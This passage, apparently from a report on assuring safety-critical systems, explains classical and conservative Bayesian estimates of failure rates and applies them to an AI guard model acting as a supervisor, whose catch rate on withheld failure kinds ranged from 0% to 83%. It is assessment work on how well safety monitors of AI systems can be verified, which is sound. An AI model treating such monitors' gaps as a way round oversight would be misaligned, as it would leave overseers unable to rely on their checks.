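A year without failure gives only an even chance of a second. To be 99% sure of one more year without failure, an operator would first need 99 such years.

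Bayesian methods can do better than this if developers have other evidence, such as a mathematical proof about part of the software or a long record with a similar system. One approach, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only a limited prior judgement and assumes the worst about the rest. Suppose experts are confident to degree θ that a supervisor never misses a certain kind of failure. In the worst case, the remaining probability belongs to a miss rate just above the limit b. After n cases without a miss, the probability that the miss rate is within the limit is at least

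θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ).

With a limit of 1% and a required probability of 95%, a prior confidence of 50% requires 293 cases, almost the same as the classical answer. A prior confidence of 80% requires 156 cases, and 90% requires 75. At 95%, no cases are required, because the experts' confidence already met the required probability before the test.

The saving is real if the prior judgement is well supported, but such support is hard to find for a supervisor that faces unexpected conditions. The guard model based on Gemma 2 9B caught between 0% and 83% of the failures in the seven withheld kinds, depending on the kind. These results give little reason to be 90% sure about an eighth kind.

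The prior also matters most where data are scarce, as Herd and colleagues show with their object detector. Changing the assumed success rate from 10% to 90% moved the estimate for people on clear days from 64.99% to 65.03%, because there were 4,242 cases. The same change moved the estimate for fog at dawn or dusk, which had 22 cases, from 22% to 28%, and for a condition with no cases the estimate would equal the assumed rate.

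Very small failure rates are also hard to verify, even with many hours of data. A system that fails just over once in a billion hours has a 99.999% chance of running for 10,000 hours without failing. Such a run therefore gives experts almost no new reason to believe that the true rate is lower.
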